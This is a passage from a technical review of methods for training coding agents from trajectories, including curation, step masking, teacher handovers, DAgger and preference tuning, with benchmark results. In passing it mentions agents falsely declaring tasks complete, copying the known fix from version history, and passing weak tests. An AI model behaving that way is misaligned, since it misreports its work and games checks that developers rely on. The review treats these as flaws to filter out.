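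In practice, the penalty was hardly needed. The student's reasoning barely changed, so the penalty made up only about 0.1 to 0.2% of the loss on average. The reasoning stayed stable mainly because the student was never trained to copy the teacher's reasoning and the changes to the weights were tiny.

Sandha and colleagues trained an adapter and then added it to the model's weights. The resulting change was so small that rounding the sums to 16-bit numbers erased about two thirds of it. They therefore computed the loss on the rounded weights throughout training, so that the student could learn from the part that would survive rounding. As a control, they trained an ordinary adapter on the same data with the same loss and rounded it only at the end.

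| Benchmark | Original model, % | Ordinary adapter, % | Trained through rounding, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 69.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.1 | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 67.7 | not reported | 68.9 |
| DeepSWE | 24.7 | not reported | 27.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 30.2 | not reported | 32.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench is measured against NVIDIA's published score of 60.7% for the original model. The original model scored 63.3% in the researchers' own setup, so 5.8 points is the fairer figure. Even that may be somewhat high, because they chose the released checkpoint from four candidates using scores on 67 of the benchmark's tasks. The other gains are between 1 and 3 points. Scores on six tests of general abilities changed by between −0.4 and +1.2 points, so the training did no obvious damage to those abilities.

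The model's behaviour changed roughly as intended. In an average pass through the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, it wrongly declared 19.8 of them complete, down from 23.7. It wrote about as much reasoning per call as before. Another language model judged condensed transcripts from 58 of the tasks and found that the share of runs with a repeated failed step fell from 45% to 37%. The ordinary adapter reduced repetition almost as much without solving more tasks, so repetition was probably not the main obstacle to solving them.

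Computing the loss on fewer than 6% of the tokens can therefore produce a useful gain for a strong student. The actions look much like the behaviour that Terminal-Lego favours. About 39% explore the code, 21% run tests and only 13% edit files, and the first command explores in 99% of runs.

This is consistent with the 18-point drop that Shen and colleagues saw when they removed the reasoning from trajectories. Their student learned to act without thinking first, whereas Sandha and colleagues left the teacher's reasoning in the context, so their student learned which action should follow it. Nemotron could also already reason well, but a smaller student may need to learn how to think about a task as well as what to do.

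Leaving observations out of the loss has a drawback that the usual scores don't measure. Zhang and colleagues found that students trained only on the agent's own turns became worse than the original model at predicting terminal output. Adding observations to the loss prevented this, but it helped later reinforcement learning only when the model trained on observations and the agent's turns together. After reinforcement learning, their 4B model scored 7.2% with this joint training and 5.3% when it had trained on observations first and the agent's turns afterwards. A developer who plans to do reinforcement learning may therefore have more reason to include observations in the loss than one who plans to release the model after SFT.

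The Nemotron experiment also can't show that training on actions alone is better than ordinary SFT. The ordinary adapter used the same action-only loss and gained almost nothing, so the improvement depended on how the researchers handled rounding. To test whether leaving the reasoning out of the loss helped the student or just did no harm, they would also need to use their rounding method to train a model that copies the teacher's reasoning.

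## Mistakes in the teacher's trajectories and in the student's own

Tests only check the final patch, so a teacher's run can pass after repeating steps without progress or making a lucky guess, and a student trained on it copies those steps too. Selecting or editing the teacher's runs more carefully can reduce this copying. But when the student works alone, it also makes new mistakes, which lead to situations that may never have come up in the teacher's runs.

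### Flaws in runs that pass the tests

*From Patches to Trajectories* examined passing runs by two teachers on SWE-Gym's issues. In 7.6% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's passing runs and 9.3% of GLM-5's, the agent used up its 100 steps without declaring the task finished, and the code it had at that point happened to pass. Between 7% and 9% of file views showed only lines the agent had already seen.

A simple remedy is to mask the loss on any turn that leads to a tool error, such as a call with invalid arguments. *SWE-Lego* (2026) finds these turns with a script that looks for error messages but ignores those from reproducing the bug or running tests, and it reports a gain of over 2 points. *From Patches to Trajectories* applied the same mask to its own passing runs and gained between 0.2 and 1.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. The small effect is not surprising, because many bad steps, such as reading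 the wrong file, cause no error.

### Building a run around the known fix

Every real issue in SWE-Gym comes with the developers' patch, which most pipelines use only to check that the tests work. The teacher could solve far more issues if it saw the patch, but its runs would then jump to the right line for no visible reason. *From Patches to Trajectories* uses the patch indirectly:

1. A language model lists what a developer would need to find out or do before the patch made sense, and which command or file view would reveal each item. Another model deletes items that give the patch away. The rest form a graph that shows which items depend on which, with a median of 18 items per issue.
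2. The teacher sees neither the graph nor the patch. It continues the run for ten steps, several times over.
3. A curator model may replace one step in a continuation with a step that uncovers an item now within reach. The teacher then redoes the steps that follow. Two checks reject the replacement if it names a file or function that hasn't appeared yet, or draws a conclusion that the earlier output doesn't support.
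4. The pipeline picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps about the first half of it, and repeats the process. At the end, the patch must pass the tests.

Let A be the set of items within reach before a step and N the set of items that the step newly establishes. The progress of that step is

$$\text{Prog} = \begin{cases} |N| / |A| & \text{if } N \subseteq A, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

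The zero penalises a run that reaches a conclusion before the facts it rests on.

One of the issues comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function that lists security rules ignored the user's filter and returned the rules of every group. The developers fixed it by changing one line to call a helper that neighbouring functions already used. Without help, the teacher looked for the fault in the code behind that function, spent about 100 steps changing it and broke an existing test. In the curated run, the curator replaced one empty thought with a search for how the neighbouring function reads its filters. That step established one of the four items then within reach. The teacher next found the helper's definition (one of five) and saw that other functions use it (one of four). Progress totalled 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.70, above the required 0.5 or so, and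 the run ended with the one-line fix.

The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Training runs | Teacher Qwen3-Coder-480B, % | Teacher GLM-5, % |
|---|---|---|
| Passing runs | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| Passing runs, tool errors masked | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Shortest passing run from four attempts | 43.2 | not reported |
| Curated runs, same number as passing runs | 42.4 | 39.2 |
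| All curated runs, about 1,800 | 50.4 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning on the full curated set gave scores 10.8 and 10.6 points higher than fine-tuning on ordinary passing runs. The student also cost about 15% less to run because its attempts were shorter. A 14B student gained 7 to 8 points.

The table in *From Patches to Trajectories* doesn't support the paper's claim that the gain comes from the quality of each run and not the amount of data. With equal numbers of runs, curation added only 2.8 and 0.8 points. The rest of the gain came when the training set roughly tripled, which was possible because the first teacher passes only about 30% of the issues without help. The method therefore helps mainly by producing usable runs for issues the teacher can't solve alone. Single-shot pairs built from developers' patches already covered those issues, and the method extends that coverage to trajectories.

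A simpler alternative to curation is to give the teacher four attempts at each issue and keep the shortest passing run. This provided some of the same benefit, adding 3.6 points, but took slightly more computing time.

Removing the checks on the curator's steps lowered the 32B student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%. Choosing at random among equally good continuations, instead of taking the shortest, lowered it only to 48.8%. Unsupported jumps in the training data therefore seem to do more harm than a few wasted steps.

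### Masking the harmful steps in failed runs

A developer can also leave the runs as they are and choose which steps to train on. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, used 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a critic and labelled each step of the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing how the run had ended. This cost $660. The loss then gives every step a weight:

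$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid h_t),$$

where w_t is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful step stays in the context, so the student can still learn from the recovery that follows. In the page-count example, a perfect critic would mask the edit in turn 3 and keep its repair in turn 5. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post about the same work, shows a less obvious case. There the label "mistake" goes to a step in which the agent starts fixing the code before reproducing the bug, against its instructions, even though the run succeeds in the end.

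The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, averaged over at least seven test runs.

| Training runs | Resolved, % |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed | 28.5 |
| Failed, masked | 29.7 |
| Passing | 30.9 |
| Passing and failed | 28.5 |
| Passing, and failed with masking | 32.2 |
| Passing and failed, both masked | 29.4 |

Training on failed runs alone raised the score by 21.5 points, nearly as much as training on passing runs. This agrees with SERA's finding that strict verification adds little, and with the result for DeepSeek's failed runs in Terminal-Lego. JetBrains Research attributes the gain to the student still learning from a stronger model how to reason and use the tools.

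The extra gain from masking is less certain. Adding masked failed runs to the passing ones raised the score by 1.3 points. But three students trained on the same unmasked failed runs with different random seeds scored between 27.7% and 29.1%, so the seed alone could explain a gap of that size. The students trained only on failed runs provide slightly better evidence. Both students trained with masking beat all three trained without it, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

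The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. Masking steps in the passing runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, which would be surprising if most of those steps were mistakes. The critic may have removed useful steps, or that training run may have been unlucky. A more accurate critic could make the method more valuable, but for now it looks like a small improvement on discarding the failed runs.

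### Selecting a tenth of the passing runs

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, apply a similar mask to passing runs, after discarding most of the runs altogether. (Their first author did not lead either of the earlier Zheng papers.) They started with 32,161 passing runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands and gave each a score, the average of five measures:

- whether the agent looked at the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last
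- how often its tool calls succeeded, compared with other runs
- whether it ever made the same call twice in a row
- whether it found the real fix in the repository's version history before editing
- how far its patch exceeded the developers' patch in files and lines changed

They grouped similar issues and kept the best runs from each group, a tenth of the total. A language model then divided each run into segments, such as tracing where a function is used, and scored each segment from 0 to 10 with access to the developers' patch. Only segments that scored at least 7 counted towards the loss.

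The table gives resolved rates in percent. The first figure in each cell is for SWE-bench Verified and the second for SWE-bench Pro.

| Training runs | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 / 8.2 | 40.4 / 11.2 | 44.8 / 29.6 |
| All 32,161 | 36.8 / 16.8 | 41.4 / 24.6 | 51.0 / 31.1 |
| Random tenth | 26.6 / 9.2 | 39.6 / 10.8 | 41.2 / 27.2 |
| Selected tenth, whole runs | 34.6 / 17.1 | 43.6 / 23.0 | 50.2 / 30.9 |
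| Selected tenth, selected segments | 39.6 / 18.9 | 51.4 / 27.0 | 53.2 / 34.8 |

Training on a tenth of the data, selected for good runs, worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on a random tenth was hardly better than no training and sometimes worse. When a mask also limited training to selected segments of those good runs, the selected tenth beat the full set in all six comparisons, by 2 to 4 points in five of them and by 10 in the other. Zheng and colleagues didn't apply the mask to the random tenth or the full set. If most of the gain comes from the mask, a developer might do better still by masking all the runs.

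The 2.2-point lead over the full set for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence than the other five leads, because Zheng and colleagues chose the tenth and the cut-off of 7 by testing that model on that benchmark. Raising the cut-off to 8 lowered the score by 3.6 points, which is more than the lead. The other five comparisons used the same settings without further tuning.

The random tenth's poor results are also surprising, because 400 SERA trajectories were enough for a large gain. With 32 runs in each batch, one pass over a tenth of the data takes about 100 training steps, compared with 1,005 for the full set. A hundred steps may be too few at the low learning rate used here. But the selected tenth took equally few steps, so undertraining can't explain its lead over the random one.

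### Shorter routes to the same fix

In these experiments, the students trained on cleaner data solved more issues in fewer steps. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, aimed directly for short runs. They planted bugs in 77 repositories, so they knew where each bug was. At every step the teacher proposed several actions of different types, such as inspecting a file, editing or testing. A verifier given the bug's location and the relevant tests picked the action that made the most progress, with penalties for length and repetition. Afterwards, they deleted steps that the final result didn't depend on.

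Han and colleagues compared students trained on these runs with students trained on ordinary successful ones. Training on these runs raised the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified from 33.6% to 37.8% for a 4B student and from 56.4% to 59.2% for a 30B student. Both students also took about 10% fewer steps. The 4B student wrote 22% fewer tokens, and the 30B student wrote 29% fewer.

This procedure could favour lucky guesses, since a verifier with access to the answer will choose an action that happens to be right over one that gathers evidence. Deleting steps may also remove the observation that justified a later edit. The curated SWE-Gym runs had explicit checks against such unsupported actions, and leaving out the checks lowered the score by 7 points. With this procedure, the problem apparently did not outweigh the benefit of shorter runs, but similar checks might have increased the gain.

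### A lower loss without a working agent

Testing a coding agent is expensive. A less expensive way to compare datasets is to measure how well the student predicts unseen trajectories. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the same collection of runs that Zheng and colleagues used. (This is a different Han from the one who led SWE-TRACE.) Han scored runs for efficiency and style, trained adapters on 500 to 2,000 of them, and measured the loss on the agent's turns in held-out runs.

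Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 runs reduced the loss by about 13%, while picking the best-scoring runs instead of random ones changed it by less than 1%. With 2,000 runs, the difference between best-scoring and random runs grew to 3.6%. Han takes this as a sign that quality matters more at larger scales.

The choice of test set probably explains that growth. The test runs were the top tenth by the same score that was used to select the training data, so only one student had trained on runs like them. On randomly chosen test runs, the two students had nearly identical losses, 0.3943 for the one trained on selected data and 0.3939 for the one trained on random data. On low-scoring runs, the student trained on random data did better.

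The loss was also a poor measure of whether the student could work as an agent. It fell by up to 59%, yet none of the 16 fine-tuned models produced a valid tool call in the required format. Predicting the teacher's next words from a history the teacher wrote is much easier than doing the task. Han avoided the usual benchmark because 7B models score close to zero on it, but that is true mainly before training. Training on Pan and colleagues' 491 trajectories raised a model of this size to 10.6%.

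### How small mistakes add up

The held-out loss also doesn't reflect the student's own mistakes, since every history in the test comes from the teacher. SFT has the same limitation because the student learns what to do only in states the teacher reached, where a state is the whole history so far, including the current code. After an early mistake, the student may be in a state unlike any in the training data.

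Suppose a student makes a good choice 99% of the time and every step is independent. The chance of completing 40 steps without a slip is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67,$$

so a third of its runs contain at least one. At 95% per step, only 13% of runs would have none.

The classic bounds for imitation learning come from work by Stéphane Ross and others in 2010 and 2011, which Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, summarise. Let ε be the chance of a slip in a state the teacher would reach, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the student never recovers, so a slip at step t spoils all the steps from t to the end. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

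$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With ε at 1%, the bound is 8.2 steps in a run of 40 and 32.4 in a run of 80. It is called quadratic because doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the bound.

Suppose the student has also learned what to do in the states its own actions lead to. If its error rate there is still ε and each mistake wastes at most u steps, the expected number of wasted steps in a run of T steps is at most εTu. With ε = 0.01 and u = 3, this limit is 1.2 steps in a run of 40 and 2.4 in a run of 80, so it grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

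The simple product is too pessimistic whenever the student can recover. If it repairs a fraction r of its slips, the chance of finishing without lasting damage becomes

$$\bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1 - r)\bigr)^{T}.$$

A student with a 1% error rate per step has an 82% chance of finishing 40 steps with no unrepaired slips if it repairs half of them, and 92% if it repairs four in five. A mistyped command is easy to repair because the terminal prints an error, but a wrong diagnosis is harder to notice. In Kimi-Dev's experiment, later turns corrected only 9% to 13% of the attempts whose first fix was wrong. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent, but a student stuck in a loop repeats the same one many times.

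Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far students drift from their teacher. They took the 7B and 32B models from SWE-smith, which were trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, and had each student and the teacher attempt ten tasks 50 times each. They used another model to convert the history at every turn into a vector, then compared the students' vectors with the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then grew more slowly. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together. Part of the distance between student and teacher may reflect harmless differences in style, which also accumulate in a history, so the distance doesn't show how much the drift hurts.

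### Letting the student start and the teacher finish

Lauffer and colleagues then created training data that begins with the student's own behaviour:

1. A random draw sets the turn, from 0 to 30, at which the teacher takes over.
2. The student works on the task up to that turn.
3. The scaffold rewrites the history in the teacher's tool format. The teacher continues to the end, without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns.
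4. A filter keeps the run only if the patch passes the tests. It drops runs that the student finished before the handover, as well as runs with three identical actions or at least 20 file reads in a row.
5. The student trains on the teacher's turns and only reads its own.

If the teacher takes over at turn s, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=s}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid h_t),$$

where h_t includes everything the student did before turn s. In one real run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The teacher then found it, wrote a patch, tested it and submitted it. The trained part of this record shows how to recover after 29 wasted turns, which a run by the teacher alone might never show.

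In the main experiment, the student was a Qwen2.5-Coder-32B already trained on 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the teacher for the handovers. The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training data | Runs | Resolved, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2 |
| Full teacher runs | 2,000 | 34.4 |
| Full teacher runs | 3,000 | 36.0 |
| 961 handover runs, 961 full teacher runs | 1,922 | 39.0 |
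| 961 handover runs, 2,000 full teacher runs | 2,961 | 40.0 |
| The same mixture, student's turns not masked | 2,961 | 31.8 |

At about the same number of runs, replacing part of the teacher's data with handovers added 4.6 points with the smaller set and 4.0 with the larger one. Extra training can't explain the gain, because the loss excludes the student's part of each handover and the mixtures therefore had fewer turns to train on.

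Without that mask, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The student was then learning to repeat the behaviour the teacher had to correct. Pan and colleagues had seen a similar drop after adding a model's own successful runs to its training data.

Removing runs with loops also helped. They made up only 3.6% of the runs, and all of them had passed their tests, but leaving them in lowered the 32B model's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. A loop contains many nearly identical steps, so even a few such runs can have a large effect on training.

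For a 7B student, Lauffer and colleagues used the cheaper SWE-agent-LM-32B as the teacher. The best student reached 20.8% on SWE-bench Verified. They report a 14% relative gain over training on full teacher runs, which implies a score of about 18% for full runs. On SWE-bench Lite, handovers raised the score from 13.3% to 17.0%, but without the loop filter it fell to 11.0%. Masking the student's turns made no difference at this size.

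If the benefit comes from seeing the student's own mistakes, later handovers should help more. Students trained on handovers in turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30 scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The scores rise as expected, but they differ by at most eight issues, and none of these small datasets improved much on the original 31.2%. A more direct test would have the teacher take over from a different weak model. If that worked equally well, the student would need examples of recovery, but not specifically from its own mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' self-correction experiment, Gemini had growing trouble correcting its own answers, which suggests that the source of the mistakes does matter.

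### Mixing the two models turn by turn

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is the older method that inspired these handovers. At every turn, the teacher supplies the action it would take, but the student's action may run instead. In the page-count example, the student might wrongly add one page in turn 3. That edit goes into the repository, but the training record for the turn contains the teacher's correct edit. The teacher then shows how to respond to the failed test that follows.

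Li and colleagues adapted this to coding agents. At each turn in a round, the teacher's action runs with probability β and the student's with probability 1 − β, independently of the other turns. The student then trains on the teacher's answers for every turn. They lower β from round to round, so the runs become more like the student's own. Starting with a high β matters because a weak student soon gets stuck, and the teacher is then giving answers for hopeless situations.

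The two students were Qwen3 models trained on SWE-Gym with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as the teacher. The table gives their resolved rates on the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that worked in the experimental setup.

| Training | 4B student, % | 8B student, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT on passing teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
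| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along its own trajectory. DAgger beat ordinary SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points, or about 20 and 30 issues. The handover method beat SFT by 1.6 and 3.9 points. This supports the result at 32B, but the 4B student's gain is small enough to be noise.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came with less drift. They let the 4B students work alone on 100 tasks and measured how much their token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the states the students reached. For the SFT student, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126. For the DAgger student, it stayed near 0.10. More training on the teacher's runs eventually made the SFT student less like the teacher in the states it reached itself, as the theory would predict.

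Both methods take more work than ordinary SFT. They need a live environment and a teacher that responds to the particular student being trained, so a developer can't just download the data. DAgger requires an answer from the teacher at every turn and new runs as the student changes. The extra work is easier to justify for long tasks, where a mistake can affect more later steps.

### Whether single-shot pairs avoid these mistakes

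Single-shot pairs avoid most of this problem when the user supplies the right code and wants one reply. A model that answers once has no later turns that an early mistake could affect, and the pairs can't teach it to reread the same file. An early mistake can still affect the rest of the answer, because the student learns to predict each token after correct earlier tokens but at test time has to continue from whatever it has already written.

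Pairs can also hide faults that a trajectory would reveal. If an agent finds the real fix in the version history and copies it, the trajectory includes the command it used to find the fix, so a filter like the one used by Zheng and colleagues can reject the run. The final patch alone looks the same as one the agent worked out itself. A patch that passes only because the tests are weak is an equally bad example in either format, but it is harder to detect from a pair.

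Single-shot pairs also lack facts behind the fix. In the graphs from *From Patches to Trajectories*, 66% of the items are facts available in the code, and 17% require running something. A prompt with the right files can supply many of the facts found in code but none that require running something, so some pairs train the student to produce a fix that nothing in the prompt supports. Checks against unsupported jumps improved an agent's score by 7 points. Nobody has measured the equivalent for pairs, but including the code and test output that justify each patch would be sensible.

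Leaving the search out of the training data doesn't prevent search mistakes if the model has to find the code itself. The model can still pick the wrong file, as Kimi-Dev's workflow did on the SymPy issue. A student trained on pairs and then run as an agent can make the same early mistakes as any other student, but its training data has no examples of how to recover from them.

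## Preference pairs taken from trajectories

Masking a harmful step keeps the student from copying it but doesn't teach the student to avoid it. Preference tuning can, because it trains on a better and a worse response to the same prompt, so failed attempts become useful as negative examples.

### Direct preference optimization

The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let y⁺ be the better response to a prompt x and y⁻ the worse one. The loss compares the student's probabilities p with those of a reference model, p_ref, usually a frozen copy of the student after SFT:

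$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change.

In the page-count bug, the better program rounds up and the worse one always adds a page. With made-up numbers, the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −20 and −15, so the worse program is more likely under that model. After some training, the student gives them −18 and −16. The changes are +2 and −1, which differ by 3. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start.

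The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall even when the correct program becomes less likely. If the log-probabilities had moved to −25 and −30, the changes would be −5 and −15, and the loss would be even lower, at 0.31, but the student would be about 150 times less likely to write the correct program than before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be no better.

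Two related methods are less prone to this. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) also accounts for how each response's own probability changes.

### Three kinds of pair

A developer can build pairs for code from finished programs, from whole trajectories, or from two actions at the same point in a trajectory. For the page-count bug, they might look like this:

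| Pair | Better | Worse | What the pair shows about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished programs | The version that rounds up | The version that adds one | It is somewhere in the program |
| Whole trajectories | The seven-turn run | A run that submits right after the wrong edit | It is somewhere after the runs separate |
| Actions | After the wrong edit, run the tests | After the wrong edit, submit | It is in this action |

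The second row follows from the formula. A trajectory's log-probability is a sum over turns, so if both runs begin with the same turns and observations, the terms for those turns cancel. DPO tends to make every turn of the failed run after the two separate less likely, including any sensible ones.

Pairs of actions locate the fault better than pairs of whole runs but are harder to find. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the Li who led the DAgger experiment) collected five attempts by GLM-5.1 at each of 300 issues. Only 51 issues had both a success and a failure, which a pair of whole runs requires. The researchers excluded eight of these because of timeouts or technical errors. For each of the other 43, they asked two language models to compare a successful and a failed attempt and look for a point where the attempts were comparable and both next actions were reasonable. One model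 found such a point in 26 issues, the other in 31, and they agreed on 20. *SWE-Trail* used these points to collect better SFT data, but the counts suggest that many issues would yield no action pair.

*What Broke & Why* recommends action pairs for web agents. If one attempt sets a task's priority to "High" as instructed and another sets it to "Low" on the same page, the pair isolates that choice.

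Pairs of whole trajectories can encode a preference between two runs that reach the same answer, which pairs of finished programs can't do because the two programs would be identical. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) pairs original runs with shortened versions and labels the shortened ones as preferred. DPO on such pairs sharply reduced the cost of running the agent, but training diverged on one of the sets.

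### Pairs of finished programs

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds test results for individual functions to KTO, so that training can reward the correct functions in a failing program. The model being trained wrote eight solutions to each practice problem by filling in an outline of several functions. The researchers kept up to one passing and one failing solution per problem, and tested each function separately.

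Scores are in percent.

| Model | Preference tuning | HumanEval | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 86.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| | DPO | 85.4 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| | KTO | 87.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| | KTO with function results | 87.8 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | None | 79.9 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| | DPO | 79.9 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| | KTO | 79.3 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
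| | KTO with function results | 79.9 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

Whole-program feedback changed the scores of these already extensively trained models by −0.6 to +1.8 points. The function results added a little more. Nechnech and colleagues report relative gains over KTO of up to 11.5%, but BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 problems, so the 3B model's 11.3% gain there is two more solved problems.

Their repair test is more convincing. They took failing programs and replaced only the functions that had failed their own tests with correct versions, and 74.9% of the programs then passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. So a failing program often contains much correct code, which whole-program feedback penalises along with the faulty code.

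The function results need to come from tests. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, and training on its verdicts lowered the scores. The critic in the step-masking experiment had the opposite weakness and missed most of the harmful steps.

A preference pair doesn't have to include a fully correct program. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) labels the program that passes more tests as preferred. This yields pairs even for problems the model can't yet solve, though the preferred program may use the wrong algorithm.

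### UltraInteract's preference trees

UltraInteract is an early dataset that combines preference pairs with feedback. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, 2024) built it for mathematics, coding and logic problems and used it to train the Eurus models, which are now out of date.

Each problem is the root of a tree with two branches, a correct full attempt at the problem and an incorrect one. The correct branch ends there. On the incorrect branch, a Python interpreter returns its output and whether the answer is right, and GPT-4, which can see the reference answer, writes a critique. The next turn adds another correct attempt and another incorrect one below the failed attempt, and the tree can have up to five turns. Every pair after the first therefore contrasts a successful and an unsuccessful repair of the same failure.

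The dataset has about 86,000 problems and 220,000 pairs. However, only 18,106 of the 96,740 coding pairs come from problems with interaction, and about 65% of those interactions ended after one turn. Most of the coding data is therefore close to ordinary pairs of finished programs.

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B and CodeLlama-70B on correct answers without the earlier turns, because they found this worked better than including them. That finding favours single-shot data, but they give no figures for it. They then preference-tuned the models on all 220,000 pairs, along with 340,000 pairs of general chat responses. The multi-turn test allows five turns with feedback.

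| Model and training | HumanEval, % | MBPP, % | LeetCode, % | Multi-turn coding, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 55.5 | 59.1 | 20.0 | 15.4 |
| 7B, then DPO | 50.6 | 52.1 | 8.3 | 20.6 |
| 7B, then KTO | 56.1 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| 7B, then NCA | 55.5 | 60.2 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| 70B, SFT | 75.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| 70B, then KTO | 76.8 | 68.2 | 26.1 | 39.0 |
| 70B, then NCA | 79.3 | 71.9 | 33.3 | 38.2 |

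Multi-turn coding improved in all five runs by 4 to 7 points, which is five to ten of the 136 problems. No method consistently improved one-shot coding, and DPO made it much worse at 7B. DPO training failed altogether at 70B.

The cause appears to be the weakness in the DPO loss. As the 7B model trained with DPO, the probability of both correct and incorrect answers fell, and the loss kept falling because the probability of incorrect answers fell more. Under KTO and NCA, the probability of correct answers kept rising. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this difference matters more for reasoning than for chat because a problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones.

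They attribute the multi-turn gains to the multi-turn pairs, which is plausible because SFT had used none of the earlier turns. But they never tested training without the later levels of the trees, so the first-turn pairs or the chat pairs may have contributed. Their only data ablation concerns SFT, and it is another case in which existing reference solutions made poor training data. Replacing the model-written solutions with the original datasets' answers lowered the 7B model's average coding score from 44.9% to 33.9%.

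### Critical actions in SEAlign

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAlign*, looked for the actions that decide whether a repository agent succeeds. (Their first author did not lead *Don't Mask the Environment*.) They collected 3,168 runs on 186 SWE-Gym issues, of which 677 succeeded. For each issue, they merged the runs into a tree for as long as the actions were identical. The score of an action is

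$$s(a) = \frac{\text{successful runs that pass through } a}{\text{all runs that pass through } a}.$$

Two actions that follow the same history become a preference pair if their scores differ by more than 0.5. Suppose ten runs have all opened the right file. Five then write a test, and four of those succeed. The other five edit the file immediately, and one succeeds. These success rates give writing a test a score of 0.8 and editing immediately a score of 0.2, so writing a test becomes the preferred action.

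This gave 983 pairs. The scores can be unreliable because each issue has only about 17 runs, which average 41 steps and soon stop sharing identical histories. Where only one run takes each action, the scores are either 0 or 1, so a sensible action can score 0 because of a mistake made much later in the run.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on successful runs and then applied DPO to the pairs. These are results on SWE-bench Lite:

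| Training | Resolved, % | Runs without a code change, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 50.3 |
| SFT | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| DPO on critical actions, no SFT | 10.7 | 24.3 |
| SFT, then DPO on critical actions | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| DPO on whole runs | 5.3 | 41.3 |

Preference tuning added 4.7 points to SFT, or 14 of the 300 issues. Whole-run pairs did far worse than action pairs, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the whole-run version also had SFT first. If it did, the pairs undid most of the gain from SFT. If it didn't, the fair comparison is 5.3% for whole-run pairs against 10.7% for action pairs.

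### Keeping the solutions varied

In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) got better results from whole-run pairs. They were concerned that DPO makes a model's attempts too similar, which wastes the extra attempts when a developer generates many and chooses one.

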